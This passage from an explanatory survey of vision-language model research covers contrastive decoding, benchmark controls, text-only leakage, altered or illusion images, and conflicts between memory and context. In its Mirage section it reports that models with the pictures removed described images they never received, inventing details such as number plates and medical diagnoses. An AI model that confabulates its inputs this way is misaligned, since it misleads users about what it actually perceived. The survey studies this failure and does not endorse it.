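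Yin and colleagues then tried two controls that favour "yes" without using a second picture. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. The table gives LLaVA-1.5 7B's accuracy on COCO. The two sampling columns come from Leng and colleagues and the rest from Yin and colleagues.

| Questions | Sampling | Sampling, VCD | Greedy | Greedy, VCD | Greedy, "yes" prompt | Greedy, close calls set to "yes" |
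|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.3 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Popular | 81.9 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial | 79.0 | 80.9 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

Greedy decoding alone produced most of the original gain on random questions and exceeded it on the other two kinds. Changing nearly tied answers to "yes" scored higher than VCD in every row.

The critique is somewhat overstated, however. Yin and colleagues conclude that the cut-off accounts for nearly all of the gain over sampling, but in their GQA results for three models, the cut-off alone raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, while VCD raised it by 2.0. (Their text gives about 2.5% for the cut-off, but none of its nine results exceeds 1.6 points.) The shift towards "yes" also can't explain every gain in accuracy. Leng and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that InstructBLIP, another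 open model, answered "yes" less often with VCD on the random COCO questions (44.8% instead of 48.5%), yet its accuracy rose by 3.8 points. The cut-off might explain that gain.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested more directly whether the contrast distinguishes hallucinations from correct answers. They took COCO questions that LLaVA had answered "yes" and measured how much the contrast changed the log-odds of "yes". The average increase was 3.60 when the object was in the image and 3.32 when it was not. The contrast raised the log-odds of "yes" for 96.5% of the false answers. Adding one well-chosen constant to the log-odds for all 9,000 questions gave 86.9% accuracy, better than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods they tested.

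They also had models describe 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object.

| Model | Sampling | VCD | Cut-off without the contrast | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

VCD used the same cut-off, so adding the contrast made the descriptions less accurate for all three models. The measure covers only 80 kinds of object, but this applies equally to every column. *CONCOR* (2026) tests VCD and three similar methods with and without the cut-off, and scores "yes" and "no" questions separately, so a general shift towards either answer is easy to see.

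### Noised, blank and missing pictures

Leng and colleagues used noise to reveal what the model expects. But when a yes–no question asks whether an object is present, a picture with nothing recognizable in it is also evidence that the object is absent. Other ways of degrading a picture have different side effects.

| Second run | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Noised picture | Fine detail, then larger shapes | The rough layout if the noise is mild, and possible evidence that objects are absent |
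| Blank grey picture | Everything the picture showed | The presence of a picture, which the model may describe as blank |
| No picture | The content and the picture input itself | The question, which the model may decline or answer as if it had a picture |
| Unrelated picture | The relevant content | A normal-looking input with objects of its own |
| Picture with the key region masked | The direct evidence for one answer | The rest of the scene, which may suggest what is missing |

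*Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) treats removing the picture as the cleanest test of what a model predicts from language alone. One of the models it tested, Molmo 7B, returned nothing without a picture, so it was given a grey one instead. A score averaged over several models can therefore mix results obtained without a picture with results obtained with a grey one.

*Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) uses an unrelated picture for the comparison, because predictions that don't depend on the image should stay the same while the input still resembles what the model normally receives. But if both pictures contain a chair, the contrast may penalize the correct answer. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) masks only the regions that the model attends to across its layers, because damaging the whole picture can also remove useful predictions. This measures what the model predicts from the rest of the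 scene. For example, it can still predict chairs from a dining table with place settings after the chairs are masked.

The choice of control can greatly affect the result. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested models on words whose use depends on point of view. GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no picture, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated one, so an estimate of how well it does without the right picture would vary by about 44 points depending on the control. Llama 4 Scout's scores rose across the same three conditions, from 39.1% to 42.2% to 48.4%. Ovis2 8B scored 48.4% with no picture and 0% with either an empty or an unrelated one.

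### Scores without the picture

Many questions that come with pictures don't require them. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives the example "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" The paper compares three scores: the vision-language model with pictures, the same model without them, and the language model it was built from. It defines

multi-modal gain = score with pictures − score without pictures,

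multi-modal leakage = score without pictures − score of the original language model,

with negative leakage counted as zero.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% with pictures and 43.6% without, so the pictures added only 1.2 points. Its original language model scored 25.7%, so the leakage, the gap between that and the score without pictures, is 17.9 points. The paper interprets this leakage as a sign that the model saw test questions during its training on pictures.

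Much of that gap may instead come from training on pictures having taught the model to answer in the right form. The original language model scored 35.1% when its prompt included two worked examples, which reduce refusals and show the expected answer format. The leakage would fall to 8.5 points if measured against that score.

The MMStar team built a better test by giving 22,401 existing questions to eight language models without the pictures. They dropped any question that more than two models answered correctly, which left 11,607, and human reviewers then chose 1,500. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with pictures. Its reported gain from the pictures was 43.6 points, so it scored 13.5% without pictures, well below the 24.6% expected from guessing. Refusals probably lowered the score without pictures and inflated the gain. If the guessing rate were the baseline instead, the gain would be 32.5 points.

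Later models had the same problem. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks without telling the models. On average, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The models often described pictures they had never received, with details such as car number plates and medical diagnoses.

The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with pictures and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If one in five guesses is right, correcting for guessing lowers those scores to about 52% and 30%, and the share kept to 57%, which is still high for questions meant to test vision.

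Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it isn't told that the picture is missing, and answers more cautiously when it is. A benchmark designer who filters questions by asking models to guess will therefore miss some that the models can answer without the picture.

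Patterns in the question text can be enough for a high score. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without showing it the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat leading vision-language models and also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The proposed remedy removes every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the picture. This discarded 77% of MicroVQA. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, so many of the discarded questions may have needed the picture. The filter also keeps questions on which the models' guesses were wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions when given the pictures, less than the 20% expected from random guessing.

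### Pictures that contradict expectations

A picture that contradicts common knowledge serves the same purpose as a document with a substituted answer. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, paired ordinary pictures with altered ones that changed details such as the number of wings on a bird. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question, so the drops might be smaller in normal use. Cropping or enlarging the relevant part of the picture helped these two models but helped several open models little or not at all.

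A model may answer wrongly about an altered picture because it relies on memory or because it doesn't see the change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* using classic optical illusions. They changed each illusion so that the right answer was reversed, and made the same change to a control picture without the shapes that cause the illusion. They counted an answer only if the model correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they are different.

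GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the changed ones. Its score also fell on the controls, which contained no famous illusion to recognize, from 96.6% to 52.2%. The drop on the illusions was almost twice as large, which suggests that memory interfered. But the controls show that GPT-5 often missed the change even without that interference. Qwen2.5-VL 3B had a much smaller drop on the illusions than on the controls, and the researchers attribute its errors mainly to weak vision.

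### Naming a subject or showing it

Sometimes an image identifies the subject of a question and the text supplies the evidence. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied this case with 37,970 pairs of facts and contradictory statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks. A prompt might contain the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question about where the tower is. The question either named the tower or used a photograph of it, and the false statement was text in both versions.

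For each of seven open models, the comparison includes only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact without the false statement. The table shows how often the models gave the remembered answer despite the false statement, first for named subjects and then for pictured ones.

| Model | Building's country | Artist | Celebrity's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 → 83.0 | 5.6 → 37.4 | 2.9 → 2.9 |
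| Gemma 3 27B | 3.6 → 2.9 | 13.1 → 6.7 | 1.5 → 1.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 88.8 → 98.9 | 25.9 → 74.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 91.1 → 98.3 | 37.4 → 84.7 | 7.0 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.8 → 34.8 | 4.0 → 52.2 | 2.1 → 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 80.9 → 83.4 | 24.2 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35.2 → 55.5 | 14.5 → 24.5 | 2.9 → 2.9 |

Six of the seven models relied more on memory when buildings and artworks were pictured than when they were named. Gemma 3 27B did not. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the largest Qwen model still had a gap. For birth years, using a picture instead of a name made little difference, perhaps because models recall exact dates less firmly. Without the false statement, the models had recalled the same facts from names and pictures, so those answers would not have predicted the difference.

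Paraselli and colleagues trace the gap to when the model recognizes the subject. When the subject is named, early attention to the false statement weakens the feed-forward layers that would otherwise recall the true fact. If the subject is shown in a picture, the model recognizes it in later layers, after much of that recall has taken place. To test this, they copied the picture's vectors from a late layer into the first layer and ran the model again. The share of remembered answers fell nearly to the level for named subjects. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap.

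In another test, a picture replaced the name in the false statement, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". The three models tested then gave more remembered answers when the question named the subject, and fewer when it used the same picture as the false statement. A different photograph of the same subject had a weaker effect, so whether the models accepted the statement depended partly on how closely the two pictures matched.
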